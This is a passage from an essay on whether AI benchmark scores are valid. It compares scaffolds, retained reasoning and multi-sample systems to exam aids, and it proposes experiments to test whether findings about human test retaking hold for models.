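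A scaffold's memory is most like the notes a student brings to an open-book exam. A student who can look up a formula still has to know when to use it, but if she brings a complete set of worked solutions, the exam measures very little. A scaffold that records the model's own discoveries is more like the open book, and one that contains a strategy for the particular test is more like the worked solutions. Retained reasoning is arguably more basic than notes, because no examiner makes people forget their plan after every move. A harness that deletes the model's reasoning therefore creates a handicap that human test-takers don't normally have. OpenAI combined retained reasoning with compaction, which made a large difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on ARC-AGI-3.

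A calculator does part of a student's work, which is harmless in a physics exam but defeats the purpose of an arithmetic exam. ComtradeBench's original scaffold was like a calculator in an arithmetic exam. It collected trade records almost automatically, and a script with no language model scored nearly as well as Claude. Examiners who allow calculators give everyone the same one or limit which ones students may bring, and they set questions that a calculator can't answer alone. Evaluators could follow the same principle by using a common scaffold and tasks that still require the model to make decisions.

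Help from colleagues is the most difficult case. If a candidate gets help from three friends, the result belongs to the group. METR's Triframe scaffold has several copies of one model propose and rate actions, and OpenAI's contest system generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem before choosing which to submit. It's unclear whether these systems are more like a group of colleagues or one candidate making many attempts. Either way, a school would not compare such a result with that of a student who worked alone and submitted once, unless it meant to include the extra help in the comparison.

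Whether to test people with or without tools depends on who will use the result. A hospital that supplies all its doctors with the same reference software can test them with it. A medical school that doesn't know where its graduates will work needs to know more about the graduates themselves. Likewise, a company buying a finished coding product should test the model and scaffold together, while a company that wants to build its own scaffold needs to know how the model performs in several scaffolds.

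People also switch tools more easily than models do. A student who learned on one calculator can usually use another after a few minutes, so an examiner can mostly ignore which one she practised with. Liu and Han cite models that did much worse outside the scaffold used in their fine-tuning. Until a model has shown that it can switch, its score with one set of tools predicts its performance with another much less reliably than a person's score would.

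### Testing the human findings on models

Because people and models differ, researchers cannot directly infer that benchmark scores are valid from the validity of exam scores. The human findings can still suggest what to look for, and researchers can check several of them on models.

| Finding in people | Prediction for models | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Gains are larger when the second test is identical | A trained model scores lower on new questions of equal difficulty | Give both sets of questions to the model and to another that could not have seen the old ones |
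| The same score predicts better results for people who passed at the first attempt | Of two models with equal scores, the one with less training for the test does better on new work | Train several models by different amounts until their scores match, then test them on unfamiliar tasks |
| Retaking a knowledge test can improve prediction, while retaking an ability test can damage it | Training on a subject preserves prediction better than training on benchmark-style questions | Train one set of copies on textbooks and another on practice questions, then compare how well each set's scores predict results in real work |

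The assumption that all test-takers gain about equally from the same practice does not hold across models of different ages, but it could still hold among models with similar earlier training.

Only experiments on models, not studies of human test-takers, can show how much to discount a model's score after it has trained on half a million practice problems, which skills it will lose during that training, or how well it will perform in a new scaffold. Psychologists can't make the same student both study and not study for an exam, but AI researchers with access to a model's weights can copy the model, train one copy for the test, and compare its later work with that of the unchanged copy.
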